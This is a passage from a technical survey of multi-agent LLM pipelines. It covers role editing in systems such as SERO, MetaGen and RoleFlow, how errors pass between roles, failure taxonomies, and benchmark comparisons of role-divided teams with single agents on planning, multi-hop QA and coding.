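In a pool of ten, each step has a 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30 chance of removing a given unprotected role. If the pool stays near that size, the role has a 64% chance of being gone after 30 tasks. Since every role in the NaturalPlan pool covers a different skill, the final team is likely to lack several of those skills and to depend on untested replacements.

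Random editing therefore gives inconsistent results. On Qwen3-8B, its exact NaturalPlan scores were 14.67% and 15.56% with two seeds, but 0.56% (5 of 900 problems) with the third. The aggregator, which writes the final format, was protected in every run, but that wasn't enough to keep the pipeline working. Either the team had lost a role it needed or the output of a new role misled the other agents.

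With the seed that gave it a disastrous score on NaturalPlan, random editing beat SERO on the other two benchmarks, by 1.3 points on OlympiadBench and 2.9 on TableBench. Random edits sometimes produce good roles, and SERO's gate is useful mainly because it keeps out the disastrous ones. Scores also varied widely without editing. With Gemini, the frozen pool, whose roles never change, ranged from 41.4% to 62.4% on OlympiadBench across three seeds.

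### MetaGen and RoleFlow

SERO finishes editing before it runs on the test tasks. Two other systems from 2026, MetaGen and the one in *RoleFlow* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026), design roles while they work on a task. SERO's first author is a different Ge.

| | SERO | MetaGen | RoleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | which roles are in the pool | roles, their prompts and the arrows between them | the roles in a chain and their order |
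| When | during training | during each task | during each task, after a failed check |
| Checks on structure | five contracts | fixed core chain, no loops, a path to the final agent | at most one edit per round |
| Test of an edit | score on one task, before and after | whether the task then passes its checks | in training, score with and without it; in use, the next check |
| What later tasks inherit | the edited pool | roles from successful tasks, and preferences among roles and arrows | only the trained router |

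In MetaGen, a model called the Architect writes three candidate roles for each task. Code discards candidates that lack required parts or contain banned words, and favors those least like existing roles. The chosen roles join a fixed core, which for programming tasks is a dispatcher, a programmer and an evaluator connected in a chain. If the answer fails its checks, MetaGen rewrites the prompt of an unhelpful role, changes one connection between roles and tries again.

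MetaGen saves a new role for later use only if the task's output passed its checks. For programming tasks, these can include running the code. Other tasks have weaker checks, such as whether the format is valid or whether repeated answers agree, so MetaGen could save a role that helped produce a wrong answer.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone, MetaGen averaged 95.1% on five benchmarks. It leads G-Designer, the strongest alternative Wang and colleagues name, by 1.9 points on the four benchmarks they share. Nearly all of that lead comes from AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Removing MetaGen's ability to write new roles lowered its score by 2.4 points on MMLU and 3.0 on HumanEval, the largest drop from removing any component on both benchmarks.

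Wang and colleagues also tested how well MetaGen adapts when the type of task changes, using 50 general knowledge questions, then 50 questions on whether one sentence follows from another, then 50 programming problems. MetaGen solved 139 of the 150, compared with 135 for a version with fixed roles and a fixed graph and 136 for a version with random changes to the graph. The result favors MetaGen, but a lead of three or four problems is little evidence that it adapts better.

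RoleFlow trains a router to build and repair a chain of roles. When a separate validator rejects an answer, the router may add, remove, replace or swap roles, and a model writes any role that doesn't exist yet. During training, RoleFlow runs the chain with and without each edit from the same starting point and keeps the edit only if it raises the reward by more than 0.005, a test similar to SERO's. After training, it applies the edit, runs the new chain and has the validator judge the result.

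Ge and colleagues tested the value of the with-and-without comparison by training a router without it. On HotpotQA, the comparison raised the F1 score from 53.5 to 55.6, but scores varied by about as much between training runs. The gains on two related benchmarks were similar in size. The comparison also increased training from 9.1 chain runs per question to 13.5.

With GPT-4o-mini, RoleFlow averaged 67.1 across seven benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the model alone. The comparison isn't equal on cost, since RoleFlow samples 20 chains for each math problem and 10 for each programming problem. It uses one chain for questions that require several facts, and new roles matter most there. These are the F1 scores:

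| Benchmark | No new specialists | New specialists with a generic prompt | Full RoleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.3 | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.6 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| MuSiQue | 16.3 | 35.1 | 42.1 |

New specialists add 10 to 26 points, far more than the 1.5 points or less that SERO loses when its roles are frozen. The starting roles probably explain much of this difference. RoleFlow begins these tasks with a planner, a retriever, a formatter and a validator, so it has no role for reasoning about the facts. SERO begins with seven to ten roles that people wrote for the benchmark. A system has more to gain from writing its own roles when its starting roles leave out part of the work.

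The generic prompt in the middle column described each specialist only as a helpful assistant supporting the reasoning chain. Specialists with this prompt still provided between half and three-quarters of the benefit. Much of the gain therefore comes from giving the model another step with the earlier messages in its context, and the rest comes from the specialist's own instructions.

RoleFlow defines removal without exempting any role, so its router could delete the formatter and spoil an answer. The damage would be limited to that task, because the next one starts from the original roles. The longer an edit lasts, the more a system needs protected roles and a test that covers more than one task.

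## How errors pass from one role to the next

Each role in a pipeline is another place where the answer can go wrong. If five roles must all succeed and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time.

Checks can recover much of this loss. Suppose a validator after each role catches 80% of errors, and repair fixes 75% of those it catches. Together they remove 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the errors, which raises the accuracy of each step from 95% to 98% and that of the whole chain to 0.98⁵ = 90.4%. If the validators also spoil 1% of correct outputs, the chain's accuracy falls to 86.1%. If they spoil about 3.2%, the chain is no more accurate than it would be without them, which follows from the net-gain formula for validators.

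In theory, a single check of the final answer does just as well at the same rates, since 77.4% + 0.6 × 22.6% = 91.0%. But the final answer often no longer contains the evidence of the error. If the router has misread Ben's free time, for example, a late check can find the mistake only by going back to the original request.

These figures are based on the assumptions that every step is necessary, that errors are independent, and that no later role corrects an earlier one without a validator. Real pipelines break all three assumptions. For example, the trip specialist can fail on a calendar problem without affecting the result. Several roles also tend to fail together on hard tasks, which makes the chain more reliable than the product suggests. If the five roles always failed on the same tasks, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. But a role that is right 95% of the time on clean test inputs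 may do worse on the vague messages that other agents send it. If accuracy fell to 90% for each of the five roles and their errors were independent, the chain would succeed only 59% of the time.

### What goes wrong between roles

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri et al. (2025) built a taxonomy of failures, MAST, by reading 150 traces, the full records of a system's runs. Expert annotators helped, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A language model then labelled a larger set, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The systems ran on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all now old models.

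MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these shares, from a version based on just over 200 traces:

| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | an agent disobeys its task or role, or has no rule for stopping | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | an agent ignores another's input or drifts off the task | 36.94% |
| Verification | nobody checks a result, or the check is wrong | 21.30% |

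*Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed in later revisions, so figures from different versions don't belong in one table.

MAST doesn't trace every failure to verification, though people sometimes claim it does, probably because a wrong final answer always got past whatever checks there were. An error that a check misses still began before the check, and one run can contain several failures. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to teams that adapt their own structure, notes that a problem can span several stages and carry over into later exchanges.

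*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to runs on newer models. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other failure mode:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The definition explains part of this gap, because the label applies when an agent approves a wrong output, and failed runs contain more wrong outputs to approve. Some runs succeeded despite a bad check. Cemri et al. studied different agents, so these figures can't show whether the three categories' shares have changed.

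*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verification failure in a sequential forecasting pipeline. The later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

Format errors can cause failures long before the final answer. In AgentVerse, a framework that recruits its own team, an early agent must list a set number of agents in an exact format. In an unusually bad case, AgentVerse on Qwen-2.5-14B, *MASLab* (2025) found that 57% of failures on the MATH benchmark were format errors that left the system without a final answer. A defined output format therefore matters at every handoff that a program has to read.

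A correct message can also leave out something the next agent needs. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one agent sees the values 10 and 10 and reports a mean of 10. The next agent has one more value, 100, and must calculate the mean of all three. If it doesn't know how many values the first mean covers, it may average 10 and 100 and get 55 instead of 40. To prevent this error, the first agent has to report the count and the second has to use it.

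Better handoff instructions can help a great deal. Cemri et al. see room to improve system design but conclude that the failures they found need more sophisticated solutions. In a newer test by Lin and colleagues on gpt-5.6-luna, rewriting the handoff instructions with PACO raised the combined F1 score for answers and citations on HotpotQA from 30.0 to 61.3. With a smaller search budget, revising only the senders' instructions gave 47.3, revising only the receivers' gave 46.2, and revising both gave 49.4.

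### Errors in a planner, executor and critic

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured errors at each stage of a three-agent chain. The planner proposes an answer, the executor solves the problem after reading that answer, and the critic reviews or revises the result. The planner is therefore closer to a first solver than to an agent that divides up work. Every question is multiple choice, so a program can mark each stage.

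Barrak tested eight of the 27 ways to fill the three roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (One part of the paper names the Claude model as 3.5 Sonnet.) The benchmarks were AGIEval (263 exam questions), LogiQA (283 logic questions) and PythonIO (127 programming questions). The reported planner errors and final accuracies give these totals:

| Planner | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
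|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 403 of 1,346 (29.9%) | 235 (17.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 308 of 2,019 (15.3%) | 258 (12.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 190 of 2,019 (9.4%) | 190 (9.4%) |

The last row uses the LogiQA accuracy of 85.5% given in the paper's text, although the paper's table lists 82.3% for the same pipeline. The later stages removed about two-fifths of the errors when GPT-4o went first, but made no net difference when Gemini went first.

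Barrak also reports how often each model corrected a wrong answer from the stage before it, and how often it spoiled a right one:

| Model | Executor corrected | Executor spoiled | Critic corrected | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

These rates seem to cover only AGIEval, although the paper describes them as aggregated across all experiments. Taken as shares of all AGIEval questions, they convert to 179 wrong answers corrected and 30 correct answers made wrong. The planners got 377 of those questions wrong, and 377 − 179 + 30 = 228, which matches the number of wrong final answers.

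Because the rates are shares of all questions, a model that follows a weak model has more errors to correct. Claude's 10% as executor includes a pipeline in which it followed GPT-4o, which got 40% of AGIEval questions wrong as planner. Gemini as executor only ever followed Claude or another Gemini. The table is therefore poor evidence for Barrak's advice to use Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That combination cost less than using Gemini in all three roles, but it scored lower on AGIEval and LogiQA and the same on PythonIO.

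Barrak credits large gains to a structured handoff between the stages. With it, the accuracy of three Claude agents on PythonIO rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But in the structured pipelines that began with Claude, 96% of its first answers were already correct, compared with 54% when it worked alone. Most of the improvement must have come before any handoff, perhaps from a different prompt.

### Tracing an error back to a role

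Barrak's program saves the answer from every stage. When the final answer is wrong, it assigns the error by a simple rule:

- If the executor was right, the error belongs to the critic.
- If the planner was right and the executor wrong, the error belongs to the executor.
- If all three were wrong, the error belongs to the planner.

This rule helps explain Barrak's conclusion that most unrecoverable failures start with the planner. A question that none of the three models can answer always counts against the planner, even though using either of the other two models as the planner wouldn't help.

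The rule also needs a known correct answer. For systems in use, Barrak suggests substitutes such as unit tests, verifier agents or agreement among repeated answers. A person can trace an error in a longer answer by hand if the program has saved every message:

1. Find the earliest output that contains the mistake.
2. Read everything that role received. If the inputs were correct and complete, the mistake began there.
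3. Note which later roles had the job of catching it.
4. Correct that one output and rerun the later roles. If the final answer is now right, the mistake was decisive.

Suppose the auditor in the Oslo example had missed the two extra days. The router's sheet lists five days and the trip specialist's draft covers seven, so the error began with the specialist. The auditor also failed by not catching it, and a record that named only one role would leave out the other's failure.

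Finding which agent introduced an error requires checking what each agent received as well as what it wrote. In a case from Lin and colleagues, a system was asked where the basketball player Michael Carter-Williams went in a trade. The first agent correctly wrote that the Chicago Bulls had traded Tony Snell to the Milwaukee Bucks for him. The second agent misreported this message as saying that Carter-Williams had gone to Milwaukee, and the error reached the final answer. Anyone who read only the second agent's output would blame the first. With PACO's instructions, the first agent listed each player beside his new team, and the system answered correctly.

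### Two instructions that conflict

A pipeline can also fail when no single message is wrong. This happened in the MetaGPT-style team that Hu and colleagues traced, where the architect and the project manager gave the engineer conflicting instructions about refactoring (restructuring existing code).

Suppose a program has a bug in how it reads dates. The architect says to move all date handling into a new shared module, but the project manager allows changes to only one file. Either instruction alone could lead to a working patch. An engineer that tries to follow both might remove the old date code from that file and never create the module that should replace it.

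The five-role calculation leaves out this kind of failure, because each specification could count as correct on its own. A tracing rule like Barrak's would attribute the failure to the engineer, whose patch is the first output that can fail a test, but a stronger engineer would still receive the same two conflicting instructions. The developer has to say which instruction takes priority, have a validator compare the specifications before coding starts, or use a single planner, as EvoMAS did. Hu and colleagues don't report how often such conflicts occurred, and the diagnosis comes from a model that read the traces.

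### Error amplification and the bound of *n*

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. In the independent design, an aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, while in the centralized design an orchestrator checks the outputs before combining them. The study tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0–2.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7–4.5 families.

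The figures don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues define two factors:

| Factor | What it measures | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level | the team's error rate ÷ the single agent's error rate | about 1.1–1.3 |
| Trace-level | extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the traces | 4.4–17.2 |

The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Based on average success rates in the same paper, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams failed 1.01 times as often.

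It is less clear what the trace-level factor measures. Independent teams have the highest value, but Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them because their agents never communicate. These teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The factor by itself didn't significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on a different kind of amplification, the ratio of the whole task's chance of failure to one agent's chance of error. Suppose *n* agents each handle one part of a task, each part is wrong with probability *p*, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The task then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* × *p*, so the amplification is at most *n*. If a reviewer corrects a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*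 × (1 − *d*).

In Banu's example, a chain of three agents, each with a 10% error rate, fails 27.1% of the time. This is 2.71 times the error rate of a single agent, an amplification of 2.71. A reviewer that stops half the errors reduces the amplification to about 1.43. For the five roles at the start of this section, the same calculation gives an amplification of 22.6 ÷ 5 = 4.5 without checks, just under the limit of 5. Removing 60% of errors reduces it to about 1.9, just under the limit of 2.

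The task-level factor is a ratio of failure rates, and it stays well below the limit, which is 3 for most teams in the scaling study because they had three agents. The 17.2 figure is not a ratio of failure rates, so the limit does not apply to it. Banu quotes 17.2 and 4.4 under the error-rate definition but warns readers not to put them into the formula. The formula compares a team that does *n* parts with an agent that does one. A single agent that did all *n* parts at the same error rate would fail as often as the unchecked team, so the limit is not a reason to prefer a single agent.

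The scaling study's breakdown by type of error is more useful than its amplification factors:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numbers drift by more than 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

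Independent teams make the first three kinds of error at rates within the range for single agents. Central review helps most with omissions, perhaps because the orchestrator has the whole task in its context and can notice a missing part. Direct debate between agents in the decentralized design also reduces all three. A hybrid of the two designs had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, and its numerical errors rose to 26.4%. Extra channels for catching errors can therefore also introduce and spread them.

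## Role-divided systems compared with single agents

Central review can reduce omissions, but this helps only if the team solves more tasks than a single agent with the same resources. Published results conflict on whether it does, often because the single agent had far fewer resources.

### What a fair comparison needs

The role-divided system and the single agent should have the same backbone model, tools and budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six parts of a budget: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to tools or outside checkers. Matching all six is rarely possible. For example, four agents working in parallel finish sooner than one agent that writes the same number of tokens in total. Researchers should therefore choose which resources to match before looking at the results.

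A single agent and a team can be usefully compared even if they don't use exactly the same amount of compute. If the single agent uses no more compute than the team and scores at least as high, coordination has brought no gain. A researcher can credit the team with a gain only if the single agent used at least as much compute and still scored lower.

A 2025 study of debate by Choi and colleagues shows how much the choice of opponent matters. Five agents answered each question independently and then debated. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages the results over 14 pairs of model and benchmark:

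| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 67.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among the five agents | 71.5% |

The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single agent. A vote using only answers the debate had already produced scored about three points higher still, so the discussion itself lowered the score.

Even a five-answer vote is cheaper than the debate, because agents that debate also read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read one another's latest messages, the same tokens would pay for this many separate answers:

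equal-token answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the result is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer and there was also a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of them, the team was no longer ahead when compared with that baseline.

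A fair comparison also requires giving the single agent instructions as good as the team's. A validator is told to check the answer, while a single agent given only the task description may stop at its first draft. A fair baseline for the four-role design would be one agent told to list the requirements, draft an answer, check it against each requirement and then put it in the required format. SERO's comparison with a single call doesn't meet this standard.

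### Equal thinking budgets on multi-step questions

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should have the advantage when both systems can think for the same number of tokens. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*. A theorem called the data processing inequality gives:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the full context does, because anyone with the full context could write the same messages and answer from them. In the Oslo example, the handoff can at best repeat what the request said about the conference, and it loses information if it leaves the conference out.

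The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly and that the team's messages contain nothing from outside that context, such as the result of a new search. Real models often improve with more computation on the same information, so the theorem alone can't predict which system will perform better.

To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela used questions that require several facts, from the FRAMES benchmark and the four-step part of MuSiQue. They ran Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capped the total thinking tokens of each system. These are the average accuracies for the single agent and three of the five team designs:

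| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner, workers in sequence, aggregator | Parallel roles, aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Neither kind of system can reason usefully with a cap of 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scores three to four points higher, and at 10,000 the team with parallel roles nearly matches it. That team is the closest to the four-role design, with two solvers, a fact extractor, a skeptic and an aggregator. However, it has no router, and its skeptic comments on the question without reading a draft.

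The averages don't show how results differed between models. At the highest cap, the parallel-role team scored 0.9 to 2.6 points above the plain single agent in all four Gemini comparisons, though the confidence intervals overlap. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue, the team scored 6.3 points below the single agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a single agent usually matches a team than that it outperforms one.

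Systems with the same token cap can also use different amounts of it. With a cap of 1,000 on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens when working alone and 480 to 570 in the sequential team. Some of the Gemini teams' success may come from this extra thinking. Tran and Kiela also tried instructing a single agent to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000, the plain single agent scored 41.9%, the agent with the longer instruction 45.5%, and debate 47.0%, so the instruction alone closed about 70% of the gap between the plain agent and debate.

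Some of the sequential team's errors came from its last step. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was missing from its final answer. Keeping those answers would have closed nearly half of the 52-question gap.

### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

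Teams catch up with a single agent when it can no longer use its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue. The single agent led when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the sequential team led at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics lowered both scores and left the single agent ahead. These tests show an effect of corrupted text, which is less common in practice than text that is merely long.

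Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the effect of context length. A single agent's context grows with every step, which makes each later step more likely to fail. A new agent starts with a short context, but the summary it receives may omit information. Dividing the work reduces errors overall when shorter contexts prevent more errors than handoffs add.

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The numbers are invented. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The chance of failure at a step is roughly 0.2% plus 0.5% for every 1,000 tokens of context, and each handoff adds roughly 2%. If a new agent takes over after every step, the chances of completing the whole ledger without an error are:

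| Steps | One agent | New agent for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

With these numbers, a single agent is better up to about 21 steps, and the chain of agents is better after that. If longer contexts caused no extra errors, which is the case the data processing argument describes, the single agent would always be better.

Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss for one model on a real ledger task and used the measurements to predict that a chain of five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The chain did better at all three depths they tested (20, 50 and 100), and its success rates were within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test a ledger short enough for the single agent to do better, so the exact crossover remains unconfirmed.

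This is good evidence that fresh contexts help, but not that different roles do, because every agent in the chain did the same job. A program that periodically replaces one agent's context with a summary would work in much the same way, and a bad summary would harm it just as much.

### Accuracy and cost on ten benchmarks

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with six published team designs, rebuilt to have the same tools, scoring and step limits as the single agent. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The tests covered 3,302 problems in mathematics, reading, general reasoning, instruction following and programming, and each system ran three times.

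| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and scored lower, which is clear evidence against them. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also scored lower, but they used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, and a single agent limited to 8,000 tokens might have lost accuracy too. Only EvoAgent scored higher overall than the single agent. About 65 of its roughly 100 additional correct answers came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Without BBH, its lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.2. EvoAgent also used 27% more tokens overall than the single agent.

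The best system also depended on the task. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, ChatEval scored 85.3% and the single agent 63.1%. On the 30 AIME problems, ChatEval scored 4.4% and the single agent 48.9%. In a sample of 371 school math problems, ChatEval's discussion replaced 36 correct first answers with wrong ones and corrected only six.

Jarvis is the closest of the six to a router with specialists and an aggregator. It plans the task, selects models, runs them and writes a response. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require search and file reading, it scored 46.7% with GPT-4.1, against 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, it scored lower than the single agent, at 26.1% against 30.9%. Each figure comes from one run, so neither result reliably predicts how the two would compare with another underlying model.

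### Planning in sequence and research in parallel

Kim and colleagues, whose trace-level error factors are no guide to accuracy, also report task scores for the same teams. Their benchmarks include a sequential planning task, PlanCraft, in which an agent crafts objects in the game Minecraft. Finance Agent consists of analysts' questions, WorkBench of office tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus of searches across web pages. These are averages over the study's nine models:

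| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The hybrid team scored highest among the teams on PlanCraft, but its 34.6% was still 22 points below the single agent. The run records suggest that the teams did worse because they divided the work into unnecessary jobs. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. The centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory and only the crafting job was necessary.

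The financial questions are easier to divide among agents. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. None has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions.

The budgets probably weren't equal in tokens. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched, but also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams. Since the two had almost the same average success rate, centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. This strengthens the PlanCraft result, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens. The 28-point gain on Finance Agent becomes harder to interpret, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have achieved some of that gain.

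PlanCraft also isn't a substitute for NaturalPlan, because it requires a series of actions in a game, while NaturalPlan requires a single written plan. The PlanCraft result is evidence against splitting dependent steps among agents, though a better orchestrator might not have divided those tasks.

Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The decentralized team's gain on WorkBench is an exception. The 45% threshold comes from a statistical term that the paper reports only as a tendency under its stricter tests, which account for having just six benchmarks. Measuring both systems on the actual task is safer than relying on the threshold.

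### Coding: small gains on current models

Coding results need separate treatment because code can be run, tested and divided into files. Older models gave mixed results. In Fu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, Jarvis beat the single agent on two sets of short programming problems, by 3.8 and 6.6 points, with less than half the tokens. This shows a gain over that particular single agent, but a plain call without the agent's tool loop might have used just as few tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests, all four team designs scored below the single agent on SWE-bench Verified, at 44.4% to 51.1% against 52.2%. The smaller differences are weak evidence because each model and design was tested on only 20 issues.

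Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested newer models on building 50 complete web applications. A lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. Browser agents scored each finished application by clicking through it.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single | Score, team | Cost per app, single | Cost per app, team | Median minutes, single | Median minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
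| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. But that team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent it was compared with. A straight line between GPT-6 Sol's two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5% at the team's cost of $3.07. If scores rise that steadily with cost, a single agent using more reasoning effort would have achieved most of the same gain.

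Vals AI also told the lead agents to verify the assembled result but gave the single agents no such instruction, so better checking could explain part of the difference. Each setup ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because the program resent each subagent's copy of the specification and its working notes with every call.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, ran a larger study in which agents built whole programs. They drew 30 tasks each from two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run but whose source code it can't read. Hidden tests determine the score.

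| Model and benchmark | Single agent | Team | Gain in points | Cost of team ÷ cost of single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, one task accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gain, and the median gain was 1.5 points. Two runs of the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by about 7 points on an average ProgramBench task, so a difference on one program is weak evidence. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as subagents, the team cost slightly more than the single agent on ProgramBench and scored 2.2 points lower.

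On ProgramBench, the gains were larger on hard tasks. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5, where the team averaged 95.5% on ten ProgramBench tasks and the single agent averaged 90.7%. The difference came from three hard programs. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the team scored 3.9 points lower than the single agent, mainly because it left out some helper code in one task.

### Checking, fresh sessions and file structure

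Lyu and colleagues suspected that single agents were stopping too soon. In 17 runs that they read by hand, the agent always stopped right after one of its own checks had passed. On one database tool, those checks had never connected to a database. They therefore added a short instruction to the single agent's prompt: try every command of the reference program, record the results, and compare the new program with them before finishing. These are the mean results on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks:

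| Model | Single agent | Gain from team | Gain from instruction | Extra cost of team | Extra cost of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 | 6.7 | 275% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 291% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 | −1.5 | 176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction to check its work recovered three-quarters of the team's average gain at a fraction of the cost. A few tasks account for much of this result, since the median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from the team. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked much longer by itself, and the instruction made it run fewer comparisons. It is therefore fair to tell a single agent to check its work in a test, but the instruction won't always have the intended effect.

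Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help less as models improve. The averages in this table fit that conclusion, but the results from their random sample don't. On the ten hard tasks in that sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The 16 tasks include those ten, so the trend depends on which other programs are in the comparison.

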